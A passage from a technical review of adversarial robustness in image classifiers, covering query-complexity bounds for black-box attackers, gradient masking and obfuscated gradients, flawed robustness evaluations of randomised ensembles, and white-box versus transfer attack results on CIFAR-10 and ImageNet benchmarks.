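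Głuch and Urbanke then prove a lower bound on the number of queries. Say that a rule suits a classifier if it does at least half of the worst-case damage. Let s be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers that any single rule suits, and let κ be the failure rate the attacker will accept. Then

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / s ).

The proof represents the attacker's plan as a tree. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries lead to at most 2^q different endings, and at each ending the attacker commits to one rule. Each rule suits at most a share s of the classifiers, so the whole plan succeeds on at most a share 2^q · s. For the plan to succeed often enough, this has to be at least 1 − κ. (Głuch and Urbanke phrase the argument in terms of entropy, a measure of how varied the possible decision boundaries are, and get the same bound.)

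Suppose the best single rule suits one in 1,000 possible classifiers, and the attacker wants to succeed 99% of the time. The bound is log₂(0.99/0.001) ≈ 9.95, so the attacker needs at least ten queries. Nine queries lead to at most 512 rules, which together suit at most 51.2% of the classifiers. If the best rule suits only one classifier in a million, the minimum rises only to 20 queries.

The number of queries needed can be much higher, because each query reveals only one label, which may give the attacker very little information. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely classifiers, each with a single weak direction of its own, and each query can test just one direction. An attacker who tests q directions and then guesses succeeds with probability (q + 1)/1,000, so a 99% chance of success requires 989 queries.

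### Nearest neighbours and quadratic networks

To get a bound that grows quickly, Głuch and Urbanke look for classifiers whose boundaries vary a lot between training sets. Their clearest case is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training example. The two classes lie on parallel line segments of length m, a distance z apart, with about one training example per unit of length on each.

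Errors come from gaps in the training data. If one class has a gap longer than 2z, a point in the middle of the gap is more than z from any example of its own class, and an example directly opposite on the other line would be closer. An attacker with a budget of z/10 can push points towards the other line, which reduces the gap needed for an error from 2z to about 1.79z. The gaps fall at random, so finding one doesn't help an attacker locate others far away. To find them all, an attacker has to search the whole length, which Głuch and Urbanke prove takes on the order of m queries.

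That result is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to an attacker who wants a share 1 − λ of the worst-case damage, for some λ that depends on z, rather than half of it. An attacker with no queries can push every point straight at the other line, which works wherever the gap is wide enough. Knowing where the gaps are helps with points near their edges, which the attacker can also push sideways. So the requirement of order m queries applies to the last part of the damage, and the theorem doesn't rule out doing much of the damage without any queries.

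If a classifier separates the classes in the same data with a straight line, an attacker can locate that line by finding two points on it with two binary searches, so the number of queries doesn't depend on m. But if the algorithm chooses the line with the widest margin, as a support vector machine does, then with enough data the line runs halfway between the classes and a perturbation of z/10 never reaches it. The worst-case risk and the query complexity are then both zero, because there are no adversarial examples. High query complexity is therefore useful only when a classifier has adversarial examples.

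The other main case is a quadratic network, a small network that squares the values in its hidden layer. The classes are two spheres in d dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network's boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. An earlier experiment that Głuch and Urbanke cite trained such a network on a million examples with d = 500. The network's estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, yet changes of about 0.18 could fool it on half of all inputs.

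Spheres look the same from every side, so training is equally likely to stretch the ellipsoid in any direction. An attacker must find that direction to know how to change an input. Głuch and Urbanke argue that this takes at least about d queries, but they prove it only for a simplified classifier whose errors form a single round cap pointing in a random direction. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so they expect about d² queries to be enough. For d = 500, ignoring constant factors, the attacker would need between 500 and 250,000 queries.

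### Finding every adversarial example

The count changes if the attacker has to do more than half the possible damage. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study a "perfect" attacker, who receives a set of inputs and must find an adversarial example for every input that has one.

Suppose a classifier divides the plane with a straight line. An ℓ1 budget of 1 limits the sum of the horizontal and vertical changes to 1, so the permitted changes to a point form a diamond. If any part of the diamond lies across the line, at least one corner does too, so an attacker can find out whether an attack exists with five queries, one at the point itself and one at each corner. Under an ℓ2 budget the permitted changes form a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough, because the line can always cut off a sliver of the disc that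 contains none of the points the attacker has tried. A white-box attacker who knows where the line is can find out with a short calculation in either case.

This is the widest possible gap between the two attackers, but it affects very few inputs. If the attacker may exceed the budget by 1%, a polygon with 23 corners fits between the smaller disc and the larger one, and querying its corners finds every sliver.

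Ashtiani and colleagues also connect the attacker's difficulties to the defender's. For certain classes of classifier, they prove that if a perfect attacker needs only a fixed number of queries per input, all within the budget, then a learner can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples, provided the class contains a perfectly robust one. So where robust training needs far more data, no such attacker exists. Classifiers that are hard to make robust may therefore be safe from some black-box attackers. But the result excludes only attackers who find every adversarial example, and one who finds 90% of them might still need few queries.

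### How much do real networks hide?

The lower bound depends on s, the share of possible classifiers that a single rule works on, and transfer attacks give a rough estimate of s for real networks. Liu and colleagues' attacks on four of five ImageNet networks at once nearly always fooled the fifth, so a single rule worked on every network they tried. If s is close to 1, the bound is close to zero, and an attacker may need no queries even when the parameters are secret. However, five networks are a small sample, and the changes to the images were large. Where attacks transfer poorly, as from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, s could be much smaller and secrecy could protect the network more.

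Another of Głuch and Urbanke's theorems links protection to accuracy and runs into the same problem. Suppose the worst-case risk is at least η, the ordinary error rate is at most r, and every altered input fools at most a share C·r of the possible trained classifiers, so that different classifiers make their mistakes in different places. The attacker then needs at least log₂(η/(3Cr)) queries. With η = 0.5 and C = 1, that is 5 queries for an error rate of 1%, and 64 for an error rate of 10⁻²⁰. But if mistakes transfer, so that some altered input fools even half of the separately trained classifiers, then C·r is at least 0.5, the logarithm is negative, and the theorem gives no guarantee, however accurate the classifiers are.

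A defender could add secrecy deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke describe a method that wraps any classifier in random choices hidden from the attacker and at most doubles its error rate. The attacker then needs at least D/(√d · ε) queries, up to a constant factor, where D is the distance between the two classes and ε is the attacker's ℓ2 budget. Two images with d values between 0 and 1 are at most √d apart, so this bound can't exceed 1/ε, which is about two queries for a budget of 0.5. Randomised ensembles, one of which has a security proof, also rely on hidden random choices.

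### When secrecy cannot help

For some tasks no model is safe, however well its owner hides it. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learning task has at least one of the following:

- A watermark, which is a hidden flaw that can prove ownership. The owner trains an accurate model and prepares secret test inputs. Someone who takes the model, and has too little computing power to train a good one, can neither recognise these inputs nor answer them correctly. Someone who trains a model from scratch can answer them.
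- A defence. The defender gives the attacker an accurate model, parameters included, and receives a batch of inputs in return. The defender must either answer nearly all of them correctly or raise an alarm, without raising it too often on ordinary data.
- A transferable attack. The attacker never sees the defender's model, yet produces batches of inputs that every defender within a given computing budget gets wrong unusually often and can't tell apart from ordinary data.

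This definition of transfer differs from the usual one. It requires no surrogate, although the attacker may train one, and it sets no perturbation budget. The inputs only have to pass for ordinary data. The attack must fool every defender that stays within the computing budget, but only often enough to push each one's error rate on the attacker's batch above 2e, where e is the error rate that an ordinary model achieves. If e is 1%, each defender must get more than 2% of the batch wrong. A typical transferred image attack causes far higher error rates on a few targets, but it might not qualify, because a detector may be able to spot the noise it adds.

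The proof sets up a game between one player who makes watermarks and another who tries to answer or detect the test inputs. If the second player does well enough when both play their best, the second player's strategy can be turned into a defence. Otherwise, the first player has test inputs that a weaker opponent can neither answer nor detect. If a model trained from scratch can answer these inputs, they form a watermark. If even such a model fails, the inputs don't depend on the first player's model and form a transferable attack.

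As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues conclude that a defender with a computing budget of about T² can build a defence against an attacker with budget T, if such a defence exists. If none exists at that budget, the task has a watermark or a transferable attack. The defender's budget is about T² because a best strategy may mix many programs, and the proof replaces it with a mixture of roughly T programs of size T.

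To show that transferable attacks exist, they build a task from encryption. Inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre separates the two classes. Half of the inputs arrive encrypted, in a form that lets a computer calculate with them without decrypting them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is from the unencrypted half, picks points very close to it, and encrypts them. The defender can still classify these points but can't see that they are all suspiciously close to the line, and gets about 5e of the batch wrong. For small enough e, the attacker needs less computing power than the defender has. (With the constants in the formal theorem, e has to be below about one in 14 million.)

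Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with a transferable attack contains a basic ingredient of cryptography, two data sources that differ greatly but that no program within the budget can tell apart. Such an attack is therefore possible only if the task is computationally hard in this specific sense. The theorem doesn't show whether classifying photographs is.

The guarantees are also weak. In the formal version, the defence leaves an ordinary batch unflagged with probability at least 13/24 and misses a harmful batch with probability at most 11/24. A coin toss would give 12/24 for both. The answer can also change with the size of the input, so the theorem guarantees only that one of the three exists for at least a third of all sizes. It doesn't provide a practical way to find out which. The paper contains no experiments, though it suggests that algorithms for solving large games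 might work with neural networks in place of arbitrary programs.

Much stronger defences exist for simple classes of classifier. The VC-dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Głuch and colleagues show that if the VC-dimension is bounded, a defender can publish the model and still withstand attackers with unlimited computing power, which rules out transferable attacks. The defender runs an existing algorithm that compares the incoming batch with the training data and declines to classify doubtful inputs. If the algorithm declines too many, the defender raises the alarm. The same class can also have a watermark, but the watermark works only against opponents with too little computing power to learn the task.

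This defence works by detection, so it doesn't lower the model's worst-case risk. It also needs a lot of data. For VC-dimension v, the proof uses v·log²(v)/e³ training examples and a test batch of the same size. With v = 10 and e = 10%, that is about 53,000 of each. For a network with a VC-dimension of a million and e = 1%, it is about 190 trillion. An attacker who put one altered picture into an ordinary batch of either size would be very unlikely to be detected, and the defence would still count as successful.

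## How can a test with full access overstate robustness?

By the risk inequality, no black-box attack can do more damage than the worst case within the same budget. Yet in published tests, models have often held up better against a white-box attack than against a black-box one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) discusses a CIFAR-10 network defended with thermometer encoding, which kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another network.

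Knowing the parameters can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore them and submit the transferred images. The network's worst-case accuracy was therefore at most 67%, and the white-box attack had missed some adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues built a better white-box attack, which cut accuracy to 30%.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the missing part the model's obscurity to an attack. If p is the attack's perturbation rule and we count errors, it is

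obscurity = AR(f, ε) − AR(f, p).

For thermometer encoding and its designers' attack, the obscurity is at least 50 percentage points. Testing on more images doesn't shrink it.

The usual cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples still exist. To avoid this, Uesato and colleagues estimated the gradient from the model's outputs, as a score-based attacker does. This measures how the loss changes over a distance, so tiny bumps in the loss near the image matter less. Such attacks cut the accuracy of one ImageNet defence from 75% to 0%, and that of a CIFAR-10 defence called PixelDefend from 75% to under 10%. They barely changed the accuracy of an adversarially trained network that had scored 47%.

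### The degenerate minimum

Adversarial training can itself cause masking. The min-max formula calls for the worst perturbation within the budget, but to save computation some trainers take a single gradient step instead. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that the loss after that step can be small for two reasons. Either no perturbation within the budget does much harm, or harmful ones exist and the step misses them:

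L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The network's parameters determine both its answers and its gradient, so training can reduce the loss by making the gradient uninformative. The paper calls this outcome a degenerate minimum.

An image with a single value shows how an attack that uses gradients can miss the worst case. Suppose that changing the value by t makes the loss t³ + t² − 0.1t + 0.1, and the budget is 1. The worst loss is 2.0, at t = +1. But the slope at t = 0 is −0.1, so FGSM moves to t = −1, where the loss is only 0.2. Taking many small steps from t = 0 also fails, because they stop at a local maximum of 0.32 at t = −0.71. An attacker who first jumps half the budget in a random direction has an even chance of landing at t = +0.5, where the slope leads to the worst case.

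Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in an Inception v3 network that Alexey Kurakin's group had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Both the training and the test used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest score, with budgets of up to 16/256 in training and exactly that in the test. The error rates were as follows:

| Target | Attack made on Inception v4 | Attack made on standard Inception v3 | Attack made on trained Inception v3 |
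|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Standard Inception v3 | 43.8% | 69.6% | 36.4% |
| Trained Inception v3 | 36.3% | 35.6% | 26.6% |

As expected, the two standard networks make the most errors under attacks made on themselves, but the trained network makes the fewest under its own. It gets 22.0% of unaltered pictures wrong, and its own attack adds less than 5 points to that error rate, while one transferred from Inception v4 adds 14. The right-hand column also shows that attacks made on the trained network are weak against the other networks. Training therefore made the attack weaker in general, which is more than making the network resistant to one familiar kind of noise.

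Tramèr and colleagues then used half the perturbation budget for a random step and the other half for the gradient step. This raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps with no random step raised it to only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better start than the network's own gradient. On the standard Inception v3, two gradient steps were more effective, as usual, causing 86.3% error compared with 80.0% for the random start.

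The trained network's gradient pointed the wrong way. The average cosine between the single-step and many-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was still large enough to follow, with an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the standard network.

These results also undermined a conclusion that Kurakin's group had drawn about black-box attacks. The group reasoned that the trained network should withstand them because it seemed to resist single-step attacks, and the many-step attacks that fooled it transferred poorly. But the resistance to single-step attacks was largely masking, so it did not support that conclusion.

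Putting the random step into training is not a sure cure. A digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way kept over 90% accuracy against the randomised single-step attack and 18.0% against twenty steps of PGD. A later group, led by Eric Wong, got real white-box robustness from a similar recipe by tuning the step sizes and stopping training early. (Ensemble adversarial training avoids the problem differently, by taking some of its attacks from other networks that stay fixed.)

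### Obfuscated gradients

A defence's design can also cause masking. Athalye and colleagues call this kind of masking obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially.

Thermometer encoding causes shattered gradients, which are gradients that are missing or wrong. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row is constant except where it jumps, so an attacker can't differentiate it usefully. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding to get the network's answer, but computed the gradient as if each jump were a smooth ramp. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works on many defences that contain a step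 with no useful gradient.

The defence's designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the remaining 30% accuracy was well below the nearly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak attack used in training. As with single-step training, the training examples never included the perturbations that could fool the network, so in this case masking left the network less robust as well as harder to test.

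Other defences add randomness, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. One of the nine randomly resized and padded every picture before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible, but an attacker needs only a sample of them. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

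The third kind of obfuscation comes from very long calculations, in which gradients shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. PixelDefend, for example, cleans each picture with a generative model before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues again used an approximate gradient for the cleaning stage, and accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the 46% its designers had claimed. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscation were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

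This can happen unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on images from ballots, and traced them to the limits of computer arithmetic. If one of two classes leads by a score of 110, the other's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is then also zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image. The attack worked again with a modified loss.

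### Black-box attacks as a check

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- a single-step attack beats a many-step one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The second sign, which thermometer encoding showed, matters most for comparing white-box and black-box robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide the problem. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 40 of 100 images and a query attack breaks 30. The gradient attack looks stronger, as expected. But if it failed on 15 of the 30 images that the query attack broke, the two attacks together break 55, so the gradient attack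 alone substantially overstates robustness.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend transfer attacks, because these use gradients from a separate model and so avoid the defended model's misleading ones. But transfer attacks can also overstate robustness. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack, although its true adversarial accuracy was 0%.

A black-box win proves that the white-box test was faulty, but a test can be faulty without one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample. Their defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 50.9% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, and adding noise to its weights raised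 this to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

### Why a query attack missed the masked ensembles

AutoAttack includes the query-based Square Attack partly to detect gradient masking. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) show in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* how this safeguard can fail. They put a small image-denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier. With the classifier frozen, they adversarially trained the front end for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. The front end looks unlikely to obstruct gradients, because it is differentiable throughout and has a shortcut connection of the kind used to help gradients flow.

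On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this front end scored 91% on unaltered images and 88% under fifty steps of PGD with five restarts. The black-box Square Attack cut accuracy to 1%, revealing a weakness that PGD had missed.

Boytsov and colleagues next built randomised ensembles of three such models. The ensemble picks one member at random to supply each prediction or gradient, rather than averaging or voting. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The suite is AutoAttack's gradient attacks and the Square Attack, with gradient averaging for the ensembles.

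| Models with the front end | No attack | Suite | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard ResNet-18 | 91% | about 1% | 0% |
| Ensemble of three standard ResNet-18s | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| One adversarially trained classifier | 95% | 41% | 15% |
| Ensemble of three adversarially trained classifiers | 94% | 91% | 18% |

The highest AutoAttack score, 90.8% before rounding, belongs to the ensemble whose classifiers had some adversarial training (with a budget of 2/255). An adaptive attack reduced it to 18.2%. The ensembles that fell to nearly zero used standard classifiers, and the best of those had scored about 74% under AutoAttack. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time scored 71.1%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one, and the software only prints an easily missed warning.

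The Square Attack failed because the ensemble was randomised. The attack keeps a patch only if the correct class's measured lead shrinks, but the two leads it compares may come from different members. Suppose the three members have leads of 2, 3 and 4, and the lowest recorded lead is 2. A useful patch that lowers every lead by 0.1 would produce 1.9, 2.9 or 3.9, so the attack would discard it two times out of three. If the lowest recorded lead is 3, a counterproductive patch that raises every lead by 0.1 would produce 2.1, 3.1 or 4.1, so the attack would keep it one time out of three.

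Randomness alone can defeat a query attack. An ensemble that chose at random among three plain ResNet-18s, with no front end, kept 76% accuracy under the Square Attack but only 2% under ordinary PGD. The front end defeats gradient attacks, so a suite with both kinds of attack can still overstate the robustness of a model that combines the front end with random choice, even though neither removes many adversarial examples.

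Boytsov and colleagues used simple adaptive attacks. Because the front end barely changes an image, they left it out when computing gradients, or built adversarial examples on the classifier alone and transferred them to the full model.

AutoAttack does work on some randomised ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues also combined three different architectures, adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255 and without front ends. PGD left the ensemble at 64%, although it left the members at only 30% on average. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over the random choice, left the ensemble at 29%. Nearly all the apparent benefit of mixing architectures came from an attack that looked at one random member at a time. (Ensembles trained for diversity need the same kind of re-testing.)

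### Attacking a simplified copy

Removing the troublesome part also worked on a single network that ensembles its own layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested this network in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. It takes in noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, makes a prediction from each of several internal layers, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the layers' scores and keeps the third-highest for each class. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10.

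Zhang and colleagues made a copy of the network with CrossMax replaced by a plain average, attacked the copy, and tested the resulting images on the original network. Accuracy was 32.6% on these images, compared with 54.0% when PGD attacked the original directly. Averaging over the randomness, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered accuracy to 11.3%. Each figure comes from 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

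They also tested the attack itself. The tester retrains a network's last layer so that every input certainly has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack and counts how many it finds. A sound attack should find nearly all of them, but the one from the defence's original evaluation found only 60%. This test would have exposed the problem before anyone had a better attack. The defence's designers had based their claim of robustness partly on the fact that attacks on their network produced noise that looked like the target class, as often happens with robust models. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a network can have gradients that produce such noise and still have very little robustness.

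### Which gaps are artefacts?

If a model scores higher under a white-box attack than under a black-box one with the same images, budget and goal, the white-box attack was too weak (apart from small chance differences in randomised models). The remedy is to combine the attacks' results, as AutoAttack does, by counting an image as a success for the model only if every attack fails on it, and then to look for a stronger white-box attack.

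When a model scores lower under white-box attack than under black-box attack, the gap may be real. Boytsov and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and no front end, and it scored 42% under PGD and 53% under a version of PGD that estimates gradients from queries. But the size of such a gap depends on how good both attacks are. A poor surrogate makes black-box robustness look too high, and gradient masking does the same for white-box robustness, so two weak attacks can even hide a large gap.

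*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that pass each picture through a learned compression model before classifying it. With one model, Hyperprior, accuracy was high under attacks that used the defence's own gradients but collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used approximate gradients. With another, CRDR, accuracy held up across the attacks, and the true gradients gave the strongest or nearly the strongest attack. This is good evidence that gradient masking was not the main reason for CRDR's accuracy under attack, though approximate gradients sometimes gave stronger attacks at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

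Raising the perturbation budget is another simple check. At ε = 1, an attacker may replace the picture entirely, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. Under gradient attacks, the accuracy of models with Boytsov and colleagues' front end never fell to zero. The tester should also average the gradients for randomised models and, for any model with an unusual component, attack a copy without that component. But no fixed list of checks is enough. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure that handles masking in deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent systems.

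A faulty attack can also understate robustness. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's changes from the previous attack's output rather than from the original image, so the total change could be many times the limit. This made the defence look weaker than it was until its designer, Stanislav Fort, found the bug. The corrected evaluation saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program.

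## Does adversarial training protect against both kinds of attacker?

Mądry and colleagues introduced multi-step adversarial training in 2017 and presented it at ICLR in 2018. The method trains only on white-box attacks, but it should protect against both white-box and black-box attackers if it lowers the worst-case risk instead of just making adversarial examples harder to find, as single-step training can.

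Results under AutoAttack suggest that adversarial training protects against both white-box and black-box attackers. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured under twenty steps of PGD.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

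Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a long way since then. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, a 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled images reached 59.5%, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists 66.1% for a 2021 network and 70.7% and 71.1% for two from 2023. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, a large vision transformer called Swin-L led the RobustBench leaderboard with 59.6% when Djilani and colleagues chose models from the leaderboard for their RobustBlack tests.

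More training data accounts for a good part of the rise. A copy of the leaderboard in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query* includes a PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained with 100 million added synthetic images. It scored 87.4% on unaltered pictures and 58.5% under attack. Yan and colleagues trained the same architecture without extra data and got 78.6% and 45.8%. The two training methods differ in other ways, but the extra data seems to have helped both scores, so greater robustness doesn't always mean lower clean accuracy.

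### One set of networks, two attackers

Leaderboard scores cover white-box attacks and one query attack. Yan and colleagues also tested their networks against transferred attacks, which allows a direct comparison. They compared Muon, a recent optimiser, with two older ones, SGD and AdamW. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and Muon evens out the update to each weight matrix so that no direction dominates the step. They adversarially trained a WideResNet-34-10 (a fairly large convolutional network) with each optimiser, using ten attack steps per batch and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

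The surrogate was a PreActResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way. Yan and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps of PGD, and separately with 100 steps using a loss function from Carlini and Wagner. These attacks cut the surrogate's accuracy to between 2% and 3%. The table gives each target's accuracy under whichever of the two attacks transferred better.

| Optimiser | No attack | AutoAttack | Transferred attack |
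|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 83.2% | 46.7% | 79.7% |
| SGD | 80.0% | 44.1% | 76.3% |
| AdamW | 69.9% | 42.5% | 66.6% |

AutoAttack lowers these networks' accuracy by 27 to 36 points, while the transferred attack lowers it by less than 4. If the white-box test is sound, it should lower accuracy more than the transferred attack, as it does here.

Nearly all of Muon's lead over SGD under the transferred attack seems to come from higher ordinary accuracy, although Yan and colleagues interpret Muon's higher transfer scores as stronger robustness across models. Muon's network leads SGD's by 3.1 points before any attack and by 3.4 points under the transferred one, which does about the same small amount of damage to all three networks.

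If that is right, anything that raises clean accuracy should also raise accuracy under this transferred attack, even when it makes the network weaker against a white-box attacker. This does happen late in training. Yan and colleagues saved two versions of each network, one when it was most robust on a validation set and one at the end of training. From the first version to the second, the SGD network's white-box accuracy fell from 44.1% to 37.2%, while its accuracy under the transferred attack rose from 76.3% to 79.3% and its clean accuracy rose by 2.5 points. Researchers call the white-box loss "robust overfitting" and stop training early to avoid it, but doing so here would give up the 3-point gain under the transferred attack.

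The choice of norm can matter more than what the attacker knows. The SGD network kept 44% accuracy against white-box ℓ∞ attacks, but only 8% against white-box ℓ1 attacks, which can change a few pixels a lot, at a budget of 12. Training on both kinds of attack raised accuracy against ℓ1 attacks to 51%, but lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 6 points and clean accuracy by 2 points.

The transfer figures understate the damage a better-equipped attacker would do, because the surrogate was a small model with standard training. Awad and colleagues found on ImageNet that standard surrogates work poorly against adversarially trained targets.

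### RobustBlack

RobustBlack examines how much more. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255 on the 5,000 ImageNet pictures that RobustBench uses. Nine were pure transfer attacks. The other four queried the target model, and two of those also used surrogates.

The first experiments attacked two ResNet-50 targets, one standard and one with plain adversarial training from 2020, using only standard networks as surrogates. LGV, a transfer attack that trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects the versions produced along the way, fooled the standard target 90% of the time and the robust one 3% of the time. BASES, which uses the target's outputs to reweight ten surrogates, had a success rate of 81% on the standard target and 3% on the robust one. TREMBA, which trains a perturbation generator on four surrogates and then queries the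 target to search the generator's outputs, fell from 90% to 4%. Quadrupling the query budgets of BASES and TREMBA didn't close the gap.

Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine robust models from the leaderboard. For six of them, the table shows the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded. "Best transfer" is the most successful pure transfer attack on each model, again using a standard surrogate.

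| Target | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success | Best transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.3% | 50.5% | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 43.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | 42.9% | 15.1% | 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.8% | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 27.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Swin-L | 59.6% | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.1% |

The first three models had plain adversarial training. The last three are newer and also had heavy data augmentation and large-scale pretraining. All three kinds of attack succeed much less often against the second group, and Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. It is a rough guide, but it doesn't reliably rank similar models. AutoAttack fooled the ResNet-18 more often than the ResNet-50, while transferred attacks fooled it slightly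 less often, and Swin-L's advantage over Swin-B disappeared under black-box attack.

The Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, was by far the strongest black-box attack on every model in the table. Even at 16/255, only three attacks fooled a plain adversarially trained network more than 20% of the time, and all three query the target. Limiting queries to a robust model behind a public interface may therefore matter more than guarding against transfer attacks, at least while attackers use standard surrogates.

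### Matching the surrogate to the target

Djilani and colleagues next gave the attacker an adversarially trained surrogate, a WideResNet-101-2, in place of a standard network of the same design. This raised success rates against robust targets by about 6 percentage points on average. On Swin-L, the success rate of GHOST, an attack that makes random variants of a single surrogate, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, and that of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Part of the BASES gain could come from similarity to the target rather than from robustness, because its surrogates now included Swin-B, a smaller network with the same design and training recipe as Swin-L.

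Averaged over 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets also lined up better with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard surrogates, even across very different architectures, as the linear account of transfer would predict.

The same switch weakened attacks on a standard ResNet-50. Success fell by 35 points on average, and BASES fell from 81% to 18%. Awad and colleagues' robust surrogates did better against standard targets too, but at a perturbation budget of 16/255, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report results at both 4/255 and 16/255 in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. At 4/255, PGD on a robust ResNet-50 fooled a standard ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. At 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled the standard ResNet-50 79% of the time. The comparison isn't clean because the surrogates differ,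 but it is consistent with the idea that robust networks rely on patterns that an attacker with a small budget can't disturb enough to fool the target.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also ran PGD attacks among four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, on 500 images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly. This is a fairer test of the gap between white-box and black-box attackers because each surrogate is about as robust as the targets.

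| Target | White-box success | Best transfer from another robust model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 2.2% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 13.6% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 5.4% |

A standard ResNet-50 surrogate fooled the robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, so matching made a large relative difference. Even so, the best matched surrogate did only 15% to 32% as much damage as the white-box attack. OPS, a specialised transfer attack and the strongest tested on standard networks, did no better here than plain PGD (5.9% on average against 5.8%). The white-box attack ran for only ten steps, so the true worst case is higher than the figures in the middle column.

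Most adversarial examples that fool one adversarially trained classifier fail on another, so the paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, overstates these results. The classifiers do share weaknesses, and an attacker who knows this has an advantage.

### Which defences did transferred attacks break?

In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran 23 transfer attacks against nine defences and warned that some white-box defences give a false sense of security because transferred attacks get through. This sounds like the opposite of RobustBlack's conclusion, but the defences that failed worst were not those trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

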